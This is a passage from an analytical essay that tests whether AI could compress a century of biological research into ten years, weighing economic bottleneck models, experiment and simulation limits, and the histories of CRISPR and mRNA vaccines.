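Jones expects the initial burst of progress from better AI to fade in many fields as the remaining discoveries get harder to make. A hundred years of human research would run into the same difficulty, so this is a weaker objection to the compressed century than it might seem. A more serious problem is that human research effort would have grown during those hundred years. If the number of researchers rose by 2% a year, a century of their work would equal about 320 years at today's level, and AI would have to work about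 32 times as fast as today's researchers to fit it into ten years.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses Amdahl's law to argue that Amodei's timeline is about right. The paper, which Liang wrote with help from Anthropic's Claude, is about the human effort needed to direct AI systems. It rests on five assumptions:

1. A task consists of many small decisions that are roughly independent.
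2. A constant share of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't infer what the person wants.
3. Somebody has to inspect the AI's output, and more output takes more inspection.
4. The person knows from the start what they want.
5. The AI doesn't learn during the task.

If a task contains E decisions and a share ν of them are novel, human effort is H = (ν + v + c + d) × E, where v, c and d are the effort per decision spent checking the work, correcting it and dividing it up. A task with twice as many decisions therefore takes twice the human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but total effort stays proportional to the number of decisions unless all four terms fall to zero and the person is no longer needed.

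Liang admits that the proportionality is "essentially bookkeeping", because it follows from the assumptions. In simulations with 30% novel decisions, a more accurate AI that caught most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but human effort still grew in proportion to the task. The simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't test them. Liang thinks an AI that learned on the job would be most likely to break the pattern.

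Liang's argument about Amodei is that if roughly 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to about tenfold. Liang says this yields "exactly the 5–10 year timeline".

With a 90/10 split between routine work and the rest, research can become at most ten times faster. Even that limit, which would fit a century of progress into ten years, could be reached only if the routine part took no time at all. Liang describes a tenfold speed-up of the routine part as plausible, which would make research 5.3 times faster overall, so a century of progress would take 19 years. If the routine part were 100 times faster, it would take about 11. A century in five years would need an overall speed-up of 20, which is impossible with this split. The most modest version of Amodei's prediction, 50 years of progress in ten,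 does fit because it needs only a fivefold speed-up.

The 90% is also an assumption. Liang gives no measurement for it, and it is a share of labour, while the formula takes a share of elapsed time. If the split were 80/20, the maximum speedup would be fivefold.

A bigger problem is that Amodei and Liang disagree about which part is slow. Liang treats insight as the fixed 10% and puts running assays and screening compounds in the routine 90% that AI accelerates. Amodei expects AI to have the insights and to be held up by the assays. Liang omits the duration of physical experiments from the model, but acknowledges that in drug discovery it may matter more than anything the model includes. Liang also concedes that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of successive insights in a few days. On Amodei's assumptions, much of the supposedly fixed 10% would speed up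 and part of the 90% would not. The two timelines agree because Liang chose a split that caps the speedup at tenfold.

### Models of abundant intelligence

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) also start from Amodei's phrase, but they ask how work would be divided between routine workers and geniuses if geniuses became plentiful. They place questions along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from what is known, so the value of their answers falls with distance d from the known answer as 1 − d/q, and is zero beyond distance q. Geniuses work out each answer afresh, which is harder the further the question is from existing knowledge, and the value of their answers is 1 − ηd².

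The key parameter is η, the penalty for thinking far from existing knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI geniuses are available in unlimited numbers and that their η is at least as high as that of human geniuses. Human geniuses then move to the most distant questions, where their advantage is greatest, and AI takes questions at intermediate distances, including many that nobody could previously answer. In the long run, AI also displaces every routine worker if its η is no more than 1/q². The model's other assumptions imply that an AI able to answer the most distant questions without a loss always meets this condition.

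In this model, answering a question takes only thought. The model leaves out experiments and the wait for their results, so it would suit mathematics much better than biology, and it can't be used to estimate how much biology would speed up. But it gives a reason to doubt that a country of geniuses would be equally useful everywhere, since adding more geniuses doesn't reduce the amount of thought that distant questions require.

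In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as manual labour. Kording gave Penn Today, his university's news site, the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand takes a minimum amount of time.

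The key parameter is the elasticity between the two sectors. Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.6 and find that output levels off even if the stock of AI doubles every six months. With equal weights and a fixed physical sector, output could reach at most 2.8 times its original level, as in the table above. Wages can rise and then fall as AI takes over intelligence work, because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs.

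They acknowledge that nobody has measured this elasticity directly. They chose 0.6 as the middle of a range for machinery and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that machinery is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. They also point out that computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, although computing power was doubling every couple of years. One would expect this if intelligence saturates, but also if firms take decades to learn how to use computers.

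### Weak links in the economy

The economists' version of this argument draws heavily on a 2019 paper on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, in which machines take over a growing fraction of tasks, and that fraction is the main quantity in their results. Jones and Tonetti (2026) summarise the findings in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, writing that bottlenecks may hold growth back even when automation is far advanced, but that growth could explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

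Charles Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links". Their key parameter is again the elasticity between tasks, which they set at 0.3. They take this value from economy-wide studies of capital and labour, whose estimates they treat as an upper limit. They find some support in computing's share of income in the American private sector, which fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously. The share should fall if more computing can't make up for a lack of other things.

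If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of the economy, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For software, which is about 2% of the American economy, output would rise by about 1% if σ is 0.3 and 2% if it is 0.5. For all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5, and would more than triple if it is 0.75.

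These figures describe a single jump with everything else unchanged. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, but only once every essential task is automated. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary.

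In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones applies the idea of weak links to research. A computer inverts matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of the dangers forward. Strengthening a chain requires work on nearly every link, whereas an attacker hacking a bank or a virology laboratory needs to break only one. This may help explain why Amodei sees higher returns to intelligence in conflict than in medicine.

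### If the fixed share shrinks

Amodei's main reply would be that intelligence will find ways around its limits, so the slow part will shrink. A ceiling of 1/(1 − p) matters little if p rises every year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the two camps' disagreement to how seriously they take weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor responds to Charles Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In the fastest Jones scenario discussed there, growth reaches 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because they think automation will come sooner.

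The reply is a strong objection to using Amdahl's law as a forecast, but it is only partly fair to the economists, most of whom allow for some change in which work AI can do. In Benjamin Jones's model, the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Kording and Marinescu note that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. Liang expects the novel share of decisions to fall as AI systems gain experience. Jones and Tonetti provide historical support for Amodei, estimating that 87% of the productivity growth in American business since 1950 would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks.

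So the dispute is largely about pace. Suppose that half of all research time is fixed when powerful AI arrives, that everything else soon takes no time at all, and that the fixed part then shrinks by a constant percentage each year. If it falls from f₀ to f₁ over T years, the total progress in that period, measured in years at the old pace, is (T / ln(f₀/f₁)) × (1/f₁ − 1/f₀). With T set at ten, this gives:

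| Annual fall in the fixed part | Fixed part after ten years | Years of progress in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20 |
| 1.7% | 42% | 22 |
| 4.2% | 33% | 25 |
| 15% | 10% | 50 |
| 23% | 3.5% | 100 |

The 1.7% is Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how fast machines have taken over the remaining human tasks in American business since 1950, and the 4.2% is their estimate for the computer industry from 1987 to 2017. Both are rough, since they come from asking ChatGPT to go through lists of tasks year by year. Handing a task to a machine also differs from shortening a wait. Still, even the low end of Amodei's prediction would require the fixed part to shrink more than three times as fast as machines took over the remaining human tasks in the computer industry. Most of the progress would also come late. In the 50-year case, the first five years would bring only about 15 years' worth.

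The share of time that is fixed at the start also matters, and it must vary enormously between fields. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, while AI can write and test software thousands of times without them. A field that starts with 10% of its time fixed can approach a tenfold speed-up without removing any of the waiting, if the rest takes almost no time. Nobody has a good estimate of this share for biology, and it can't be derived from the models.

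The models' main conclusion still holds despite the reply. Once waiting takes up most of the time in a field, making AI cleverer does little, and further progress depends on how quickly the waiting shrinks. But the specific ceilings no longer hold, especially for throughput, because people can build more laboratories. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence combined with five times as many experiments would give ten times the output. American capital of all kinds grew by about 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, according to the official figures that Kording and Marinescu cite. At that pace, the number of experiments would rise by only 40% in a decade, which would raise the ceiling from 2 to 2.8. A fivefold rise in ten years would require growth of about 17% a year, and each experiment would still take as long as before.

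## Would more or smarter AI overcome the limits?

The models in the previous section either hold waiting time fixed or let it shrink at roughly the historical pace. Some readers who discussed Amodei's essay online in October 2024 thought a much more capable AI would eliminate it far sooner. Powerful AI could presumably help design its successors, yet Amodei seemed to assume it would stay only a little smarter than the best people for five to ten years. These readers also doubted that anyone could be sure a bottleneck was unavoidable when AI would put more thought into the problem than humanity has put into any subject so far.

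One of them expected that if AI beat top human experts in 2027 and people then went as fast as they could, energy production would grow about ten-billion-fold by 2035. It would have to double roughly every three months for eight years. Amodei speculates in a footnote about what AI might discover, and mentions a more selective version of CRISPR, better implants and ways to regrow tissue.

### Footnote 10

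In footnote 10, as mentioned earlier, Amodei plays down the effect of self-improvement. His reason is the "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence".

Amodei's air force example shows the weakness in this argument, because extra pilots would be useful if they could build planes. Returns diminish when everything else stays the same, but his critics were asking whether a much smarter AI would leave everything else the same, so he comes close to assuming what he needs to show. In the long run, he himself expects AI to change other things by helping to build bigger accelerators and better experimental methods.

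The argument isn't entirely circular, because he has separate reasons to think some limits are real, such as the time cells take to grow. But he says only that these limits will "eventually" dominate, which could happen at ten times the normal pace of research or at a thousand.

Steeply diminishing returns can also add up to a large speedup. Suppose that waiting takes up a tenth of the original time, so research can go at most ten times faster, and that each tenfold rise in intelligence halves the waiting. Three such rises would lift the maximum to 20, then 40, then 80 times the original pace. That is only an eightfold gain from a thousandfold rise in intelligence, but 80 times the original pace would be far beyond anything Amodei predicts for the first decade.

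It is unclear how soon AI could become a thousand times more capable, or what that would mean. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, estimates the growth of "effective compute", a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on them rises about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute roughly tenfold a year. If tenfold compute meant tenfold intelligence in the example above, the maximum pace of research would double every year. But Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in compute might bring steady gains in ability, exponential gains or anything in between.

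Amodei may have another reason for expecting a moderate pace. In footnote 2, he responds to readers who find his predictions tame by saying that his pace is probably close to the most that society could absorb without "extreme turbulence". If he means that people would hold AI back, his forecast depends partly on a political choice and is weaker evidence about the returns to intelligence. But he doesn't explain who would slow AI down, and he also writes that its basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable because market forces drive them.

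### More copies and better minds

The complaint that Amodei leaves out superintelligence is partly a disagreement about what the word means. Genewein and colleagues define "artificial superintelligence" as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years and the technology of 2010, while taking a tenth of the time or less. They think millions or billions of human-level AIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would probably qualify. A country of geniuses might therefore count as a superintelligence even if none of its members got smarter.

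Digital researchers also have advantages that a human research institute can't match. An AI that has spent months learning a speciality can be copied a thousand times, with its memories intact. Copies can share what they learn directly, and they can hold far more in working memory than a person can. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that keeping computer chips improving at their traditional rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They argue that a company could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours if it set aside its other computing work. They add that this increases only the thinking, and that the new researchers would still have to run experiments.

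### Thinkism and the falling apple

Two older essays take opposite views on how far thinking can go without experiments. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than people appears on 12 February 2045. He asks what happens the next day and answers "not much". Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone, and he argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every scientific paper and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. He adds that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

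Kelly still accepts that AI would speed up science, and hopes it would do so significantly. He argues against an overnight Singularity, which Amodei also rejects, and gives no reason to think that a century of progress couldn't happen in ten years.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the other side in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice the stars flickering in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The first message is 4,194,304 bits long and takes about seven weeks to arrive. Physicists and cryptographers then study it for ten years before the next one arrives. They work out that the messages are pictures of a universe with five spatial dimensions and deduce much of its physics.

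Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would, by the third frame, be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one hypothesis among others, though perhaps not the favourite.

The plot supports Kelly more than the moral does. After the first message, brilliant people scrutinise two theories for years without ruling out either. The start of the second message supports one of them almost at once, and the third forces a major revision. The scientists can produce theories by thinking, but they need more data to choose between them.

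The humans eventually conclude that the senders are slow, rather dim beings who are running the human universe as a computer simulation. Even with their superior intelligence, the humans need laboratories in the outside world to escape, so they trick some into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. The escape takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans, which makes the humans about 60 billion times faster. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, an AI would get 300 days of thinking in those three days.

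### Drawing more from existing data

The amount of data sets a precise limit on what anyone can learn from it. As Yudkowsky explains, one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Twenty perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could therefore pick out one explanation from a million, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

Biological data are much less informative than that. If a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer with probability e, it provides at most 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). A test that is wrong 10% of the time provides up to 0.53 bits, so finding the right explanation among a million takes at least 38 tests on average. If the test is wrong 40% of the time, it takes nearly 700, and if it is wrong half the time, no number of tests is enough. Human scientists probably use far more tests than these minimums,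 so a better analyst could need many fewer than they do, but not fewer than the minimums.

More of the same data can't settle some questions. Suppose medical records show that patients with more of a certain protein in their brains decline faster. The protein may be causing the damage or resulting from it. If both theories predict the same records, rereading the records can't show which is right. Somebody has to remove the protein and see what happens, or find people whose genes already keep it low. A clever AI might think of looking for those people, which would save years if the data on them already existed.

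Genewein and colleagues describe a further obstacle, the "abstraction barrier". Today's AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already put into words, and may be unable to form new ones from raw measurements. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, and think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. This is the opposite of Yudkowsky's intuition about the apple, and neither side has run the experiment.

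In mathematics, where nobody has to wait for measurements, AI already does much more than repeat what people know. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof by an OpenAI system that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The proof is evidence against a very strict version of the barrier, but it is weaker evidence about biology, where a new concept also has to match something in a cell.

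Better analysis could save the years that scientists spend overlooking what their data already imply, and the cost of experiments whose answers are already recorded, but it can't supply measurements that nobody has taken.

### Choosing better experiments

An AI could also make each new experiment more informative. Amodei suggests in a footnote that it might learn enough from a first round of experiments to focus the second on the key questions.

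Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a dangerous bacterium and that a test takes a week. Testing one compound at a time takes almost ten years on average. A smarter scientist tests a mixture of half the compounds to learn which half contains the one that works, then keeps halving that group, which takes ten weeks. An even better method is to give each compound a different ten-digit code of zeros and ones and make ten mixtures, one for each position in the code, each containing all the compounds with a 1 in that position. The ten results give the code of the compound that works, and since all the mixtures can be tested at once, finding it takes one week.

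No design can take less than one week. A laboratory with 1,000 dishes could also finish in a week by testing every compound separately, though it would run 100 times as many tests as the clever design. The clever design would therefore save that laboratory money but no time, although it is years faster than testing the compounds one at a time in a single dish.

The trick also relies on the compounds not interfering with each other and on exactly one of them working. If the bacterium died only when two particular compounds were present together, there would be 499,500 possible pairs. Scientists often don't know which situation they are in until they have run the first experiment, and if the result surprises them, they need another round. Smarter AI can avoid the rounds that people waste on badly chosen questions, but it would still need the ones that depend on a result nobody could have predicted.

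### Replacing experiments with simulation

If a computer could predict what a cell would do, researchers wouldn't have to wait for the cell to do it. AI has already benefited enormously from practice in simulation. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can potentially run billions of attempts at a simulated task, and that the game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess this way in four hours. But chess can be simulated exactly because its rules are short and completely known, and nobody has a complete list of the rules for a cell.

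Kelly accepts that people will one day simulate cells and run the simulations very fast, but he objects that they will have to test the simulations against real cells, which grow and react at their own speed. Genewein and colleagues similarly treat real time as a fundamental limit for any experiment that a computer can't simulate precisely enough, such as experiments on organisms, economies or the weather.

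Researchers may be able to test a simulation once and use it many times, which weakens this objection. Suppose a project needs twenty animal studies in sequence, each lasting six months, for a total of ten years. If scientists spent two years building and checking a simulation, used it for the first nineteen studies, and ran the last one on real animals, they could finish in about two and a half years.

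The simulation would have to be very good, though. If each step builds on the one before and the simulation is right 90% of the time, the chance that ten steps in a row are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% accuracy, it is about 90%. With a mediocre simulation, researchers would have to keep stopping to check it against real cells. They would most want to use the simulation for new types of drugs, but those might act on parts of the cell that nobody had tested it on.

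Even a rough simulation could save a lot of time by discarding hopeless candidates. Whether it could also replace some tests that regulators require depends on how well it predicts results in people.

### Building faster laboratories

Robots can work around the clock, which would give a laboratory 168 working hours a week instead of about 40. Some of Amodei's critics expected humanoid robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold compared with relying on people, and some hoped that molecular machines would speed them up much more.

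A tenfold gain is plausible when handling or queueing takes up most of an experiment's time. But if cells need one day of handling and six days of growth, robots that work ten times faster only shorten the experiment from 7 days to 6.1. Researchers can sometimes switch to a faster-growing organism, such as the salt-marsh bacterium McCarty recommends. That helps when they only want to copy DNA, but they usually need human neurons to answer a question about human neurons.

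Robots could do much more for throughput. The fivefold increase in experiments over ten years in the previous section required growth of about 17% a year. If automated factories could double the number of laboratories every year, the same increase would take about two years and four months, and after ten years the increase would be a thousandfold. Nobody has built such factories. Genewein and colleagues point out that manufacturing takes time, energy and materials however intelligent the designer is, and the first generation of robots would have to come from ordinary factories.

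### When every step includes a wait

A related worry is that AI will run out of data to learn from. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, accepts that the shortage will slow AI down but argues that its progress will still accelerate. Its author, Tom Davidson, expects AI to improve its own software inside a datacentre until it can learn a skill from as few examples as a person needs. It would then learn ordinary jobs from recordings. If 1,000 people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of every job.

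Davidson answers one doubt about the virtual biologist by arguing convincingly that a good way of learning tends to work in many fields, as it does for humans, whose ability to learn evolved long before string theory. Recordings of 1,000 biologists could teach an AI to do what biologists do, but they wouldn't reveal what causes Alzheimer's disease, because none of the biologists know.

Davidson's argument about acceleration doesn't carry over to biology either. Suppose the first improvement to AI takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten improvements then take about 24 months. If a shortage of data makes every step 50% longer, the total rises to about 36 months, but each step still takes half as long as the last, so Davidson is right that this kind of slowdown doesn't stop the acceleration.

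A fixed wait does stop the acceleration. If every improvement also requires a six-month animal study, the ten improvements take 84 months. The tenth, which would take about 17 hours without the study, takes just over six months, as does every later one.

In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a Forethought podcast episode from November, Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss whether an intelligence explosion could halt because AI excels in the lab but not in the real world. Davidson thinks it wouldn't. He may well be right about AI research, where most experiments run on computers. But an AI that became vastly smarter through that research would still have to wait for the results of its first experiment on mice.

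### Which limits could give way

Amodei's critics are right that many of the limits are not fixed. The number of laboratories, their opening hours, the price of DNA, badly designed experiments and overlooked data all reflect what people have so far been able to afford or think of. Much smarter AI would probably ease all of these limits, and ten years is a long time to do it in. Many human rules could change too, though changing them takes agreement as well as ideas.

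The lasting limits include physical law, the short range of forecasts in chaotic systems, and the impossibility of learning the answer to a question from data that contain no information about it. These limits may be far from current performance. Yudkowsky warns that when people hear that something has a limit, they assume the limit is close to what they are used to. Erasing one bit at room temperature, for example, takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 400 watts. If each operation erases 16 bits, the chip uses nearly 30 million times the minimum energy.

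Some waits will remain because the question is about what happens over a long time, such as whether a treatment lets people live to 150. An early sign that reliably predicted the long-term result would shorten the wait, but whether one exists is a fact about the human body that no amount of intelligence can change.

How far biology could speed up depends on many unknowns, such as how many of the remaining discoveries have to come one after another and how much detail a simulated cell needs to predict what a real one does. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can say today whether superintelligence could cure ageing. A perfect solution to a problem may be out of reach for any computer even when an approximate one is easy to find. Chess programs, for example, play superbly without searching every possible game. For many problems, they argue, we can only learn how good an approximate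 solution can be by finding it and running it.

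## What past discoveries show about the value of more talent

If nobody can calculate how far intelligence would speed up biology, past discoveries are the next best guide. Amodei bases his guess of a tenfold speedup on three patterns he sees in them. First, a tiny number of researchers make the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries come from skill rather than random search. Second, scientists could often have made these discoveries years earlier. Third, successful projects are often "scrappy", or afterthoughts that nobody expected much from, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than money.

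His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that scientists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

### CRISPR from 1987 to 2013

In the 1980s, nobody knew that CRISPR was part of an immune system. *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence* (Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre, 2018) describes how Ishino first came across it in 1987. While reading the DNA next to a gene in *E. coli*, he found five copies of the same short sequence, with 32 letters of other DNA between copies. Reading that stretch took several months, compared with a day now. Nothing in the databases resembled the repeated sequence, and there was too little sequence data to guess what it did.

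Biologists now know that the DNA between the repeats comes from viruses that have attacked the bacterium's ancestors. The bacterium copies this DNA into RNA, which guides a cutting protein, such as Cas9, to any matching virus. To edit a gene, researchers supply a guide RNA that matches it. The protein cuts the gene, and researchers can disable or rewrite the gene when the cell repairs the cut.

The steps below come mostly from Lander's *The Heroes of CRISPR* and the Broad Institute's *CRISPR Timeline*. Lander led the Broad Institute, which was fighting the University of California over CRISPR patents, and critics accused him of playing down the Californian side's work. That dispute is about credit and hardly affects the order of events.

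| Years | Step | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | Francisco Mojica finds similar repeats in salt-loving microbes and links them to Ishino's | New sequencing, then someone to see the connection |
| 1995–2002 | Researchers find repeats in about 40 microbes, with a set of genes beside them | New tools: machines that could read whole genomes |
| 2003 | Mojica matches the DNA between the repeats to viruses and infers an immune system | A bigger database, then someone to search it |
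| 2003–2005 | Four journals reject his paper before a fifth publishes it | Better judgement by editors |
| 2005–2007 | Scientists at Danisco, a food company, watch bacteria become immune by storing virus DNA | New experiments |
| 2008 | Two groups show that RNA guides the system and that it attacks DNA | New experiments |
| 2008–2010 | Sylvain Moineau's group shows that Cas9 cuts DNA at a precise point | New experiments, and a lucky find of a bacterium in which the process ran slowly |
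| 2011 | Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jörg Vogel find a second RNA that the system needs | A new tool: much faster sequencing |
| 2011–2012 | Two groups make Cas9 cut DNA at sites of their choice in a test tube | New experiments |
| 2011–2013 | Feng Zhang's and George Church's groups edit genes in human cells | New experiments |

Once the evidence was complete, researchers needed very little of the 25 years to work out what it meant. Mojica had searched before 2003 and found nothing, because the matching viruses weren't yet in the database. He tried again in August 2003 and went through 4,500 pieces of DNA in a week. Only 88 resembled any known sequence, but two-thirds of those matched viruses or other invaders of the microbe that carried the DNA.

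The idea of using CRISPR for gene editing came quickly. Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer proposed it in 2008, three years after the first papers on CRISPR as an immune system, in the same paper that showed the system attacks DNA. They applied for a patent but abandoned the application because they had too little experimental evidence. Zhang read the entire CRISPR literature in a Miami hotel room in February 2011. By April he had a weak effect in human cells, and he then spent about a year making it strong.

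A country of geniuses could still have saved a lot of time. If it had started in August 2003 with the same laboratories, lost no time to journal publication, and spent a year on each of five rounds of experiments, it would have finished in 2008 instead of January 2013, about twice as fast. Running some rounds at the same time would have saved more, although the sequencing method behind the 2011 discovery was still new in 2007.

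Amodei also believes that hundreds of major discoveries are waiting for smarter scientists, but his own figures suggest fewer. If major discoveries become possible at a rate of one a year, and scientists make each of them 25 years late, about 25 are overdue at any moment, because the number waiting is the yearly rate times the average delay. For hundreds to be waiting, the average delay would have to be hundreds of years, or there would have to be many discoveries that people would never have made. Clearing a backlog of 25 would be a very good start, but the compressed century requires 50 to 100 discoveries, and the rest would have to come from new data and new tools.

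### mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise it. According to Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA*, an extract from a history in *Nature*, in 1978 scientists first carried mRNA into mouse and human cells inside fatty bubbles called liposomes. Few of them thought of mRNA as a medicine, partly because nobody could yet make it in a laboratory.

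That delay was due to a missing tool, which a team of Harvard biologists supplied in 1984. Robert Malone then mixed manufactured mRNA with a new kind of positively charged liposome. UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021) credits the liposome to the biochemist Philip Felgner. By 1990 researchers had injected mRNA into mice and found that the animals' muscles made the protein it encoded.

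The next 15 years fit Amodei's account much better. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, kept failing to win grants for her work on mRNA, and the university demoted her in 1995. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman reported that changing some of the building blocks of mRNA made cells produce more protein and greatly reduced the immune system's reaction to the mRNA. A researcher quoted in *The Academic Basis and Promise of mRNA Vaccines* calls this "the big breakthrough". A paper from IFP, an American think tank that studies innovation, argues that even then, poor awareness of the research held the technology back and made it harder for them to bring it to market.

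They also needed better packaging, because mRNA breaks down quickly in the body. The tiny fat particles that solved this problem came largely from Pieter Cullis's laboratory in Vancouver. The UBC Life Sciences Institute, which Cullis once directed, describes the vaccines as the work of hundreds of scientists over decades. Once all the parts existed, progress was fast. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in March 2020, 65 days after scientists published the virus's genome.

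The neglect of Karikó's mRNA research is good evidence that science wastes talent. But she already had the idea and needed funding, and ten more researchers like her would have applied to the same grant committees. Powerful AI would help if it ran its own laboratories or if funders trusted its judgement. If it only sent the same committees more unusual proposals, they might overlook good ones even more easily.

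### Independent discoveries

Three groups independently reported the link between CRISPR and viruses in 2005. In 2012 two groups got Cas9 to cut DNA at chosen sites. Virginijus Siksnys submitted his paper two months before Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna submitted theirs, but the journal *Cell* rejected his after six days, and theirs was published first.

Scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries and inventions. They argued that these become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. If so, more talent may do little to speed up any one discovery. Suppose the necessary knowledge takes 16 years to appear, and three groups then need two years to find the answer. Thirty equally good groups might find it in ten weeks, but the total time would fall only from 18 years to a little over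 16.

Amodei could reply that people also create the prerequisites. Engineers built the sequencing machines and biologists filled the databases, so a country of geniuses might speed up that work too.

Multiple discoveries, those made independently by more than one person, can also be used to roughly estimate how many discoveries people miss. The sociologists Robert Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 of them, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. The psychologist Dean Simonton later argued that counts like these look like the result of chance. If each possible discovery attracts an average of μ successful attempts, the share with exactly k discoverers is μᵏe^(−μ)/k!, and discoveries with two discoverers should be 3/μ times as common as those with three. Merton and Barber's counts imply a μ of about 0.85, which would leave 43% of possible discoveries with no discoverer.

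If only 57% of possible discoveries are made, science misses a great deal, which is encouraging for Amodei. But ten times as many attempts would raise that share to nearly 100%, which is only about 1.7 times as many discoveries. Most of the extra effort would repeat discoveries others had made. Even perfect coordination couldn't increase the gain further, because there would be almost nothing left to find. The calculation is crude, since it treats every discovery as equally easy and ignores new ones that each discovery makes possible. Smarter researchers could also make discoveries that were too hard for anyone before.

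### The same few people

Amodei is right that the same names recur. Karl Deisseroth, Edward Boyden and Feng Zhang developed optogenetics together at Stanford. Deisseroth's laboratory later invented CLARITY, a way of making brains transparent. Boyden's laboratory invented expansion microscopy, which enlarges tissue to make details visible, and Zhang adapted CRISPR to human cells. Amodei lists all four techniques in his essay.

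Luck alone would rarely produce repeat discoveries like these. If 100 major discoveries were distributed at random among 10,000 equally able researchers, there would be only about a 40% chance that any of them made two. But Deisseroth, Boyden and Zhang also had the same early training and well-equipped laboratories at rich universities, so it is hard to tell how much of their success was due to intelligence.

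In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper could come at any point in their sequence of publications. Some scientists did consistently better than others, though, and the data fitted well with a simple model in which a paper's impact is luck multiplied by a personal factor that is stable over a career. That supports Amodei, but the personal factor could include a famous name or a large budget.

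Early success brings researchers more funding. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, compared young Dutch researchers who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The winners received more than twice as much funding over the next eight years, although reviewers had given the two groups nearly identical scores.

The history of CRISPR suggests that repeat discoverers are most common among people who build tools. Zhang is a clear example, but most of those who worked out the nature of CRISPR made one or two contributions each. Lander counts about a dozen scientists whose work was essential. Several, including Mojica and Marraffini, did that work early in their careers, so nobody could have identified them from their track records.

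### Small and neglected projects

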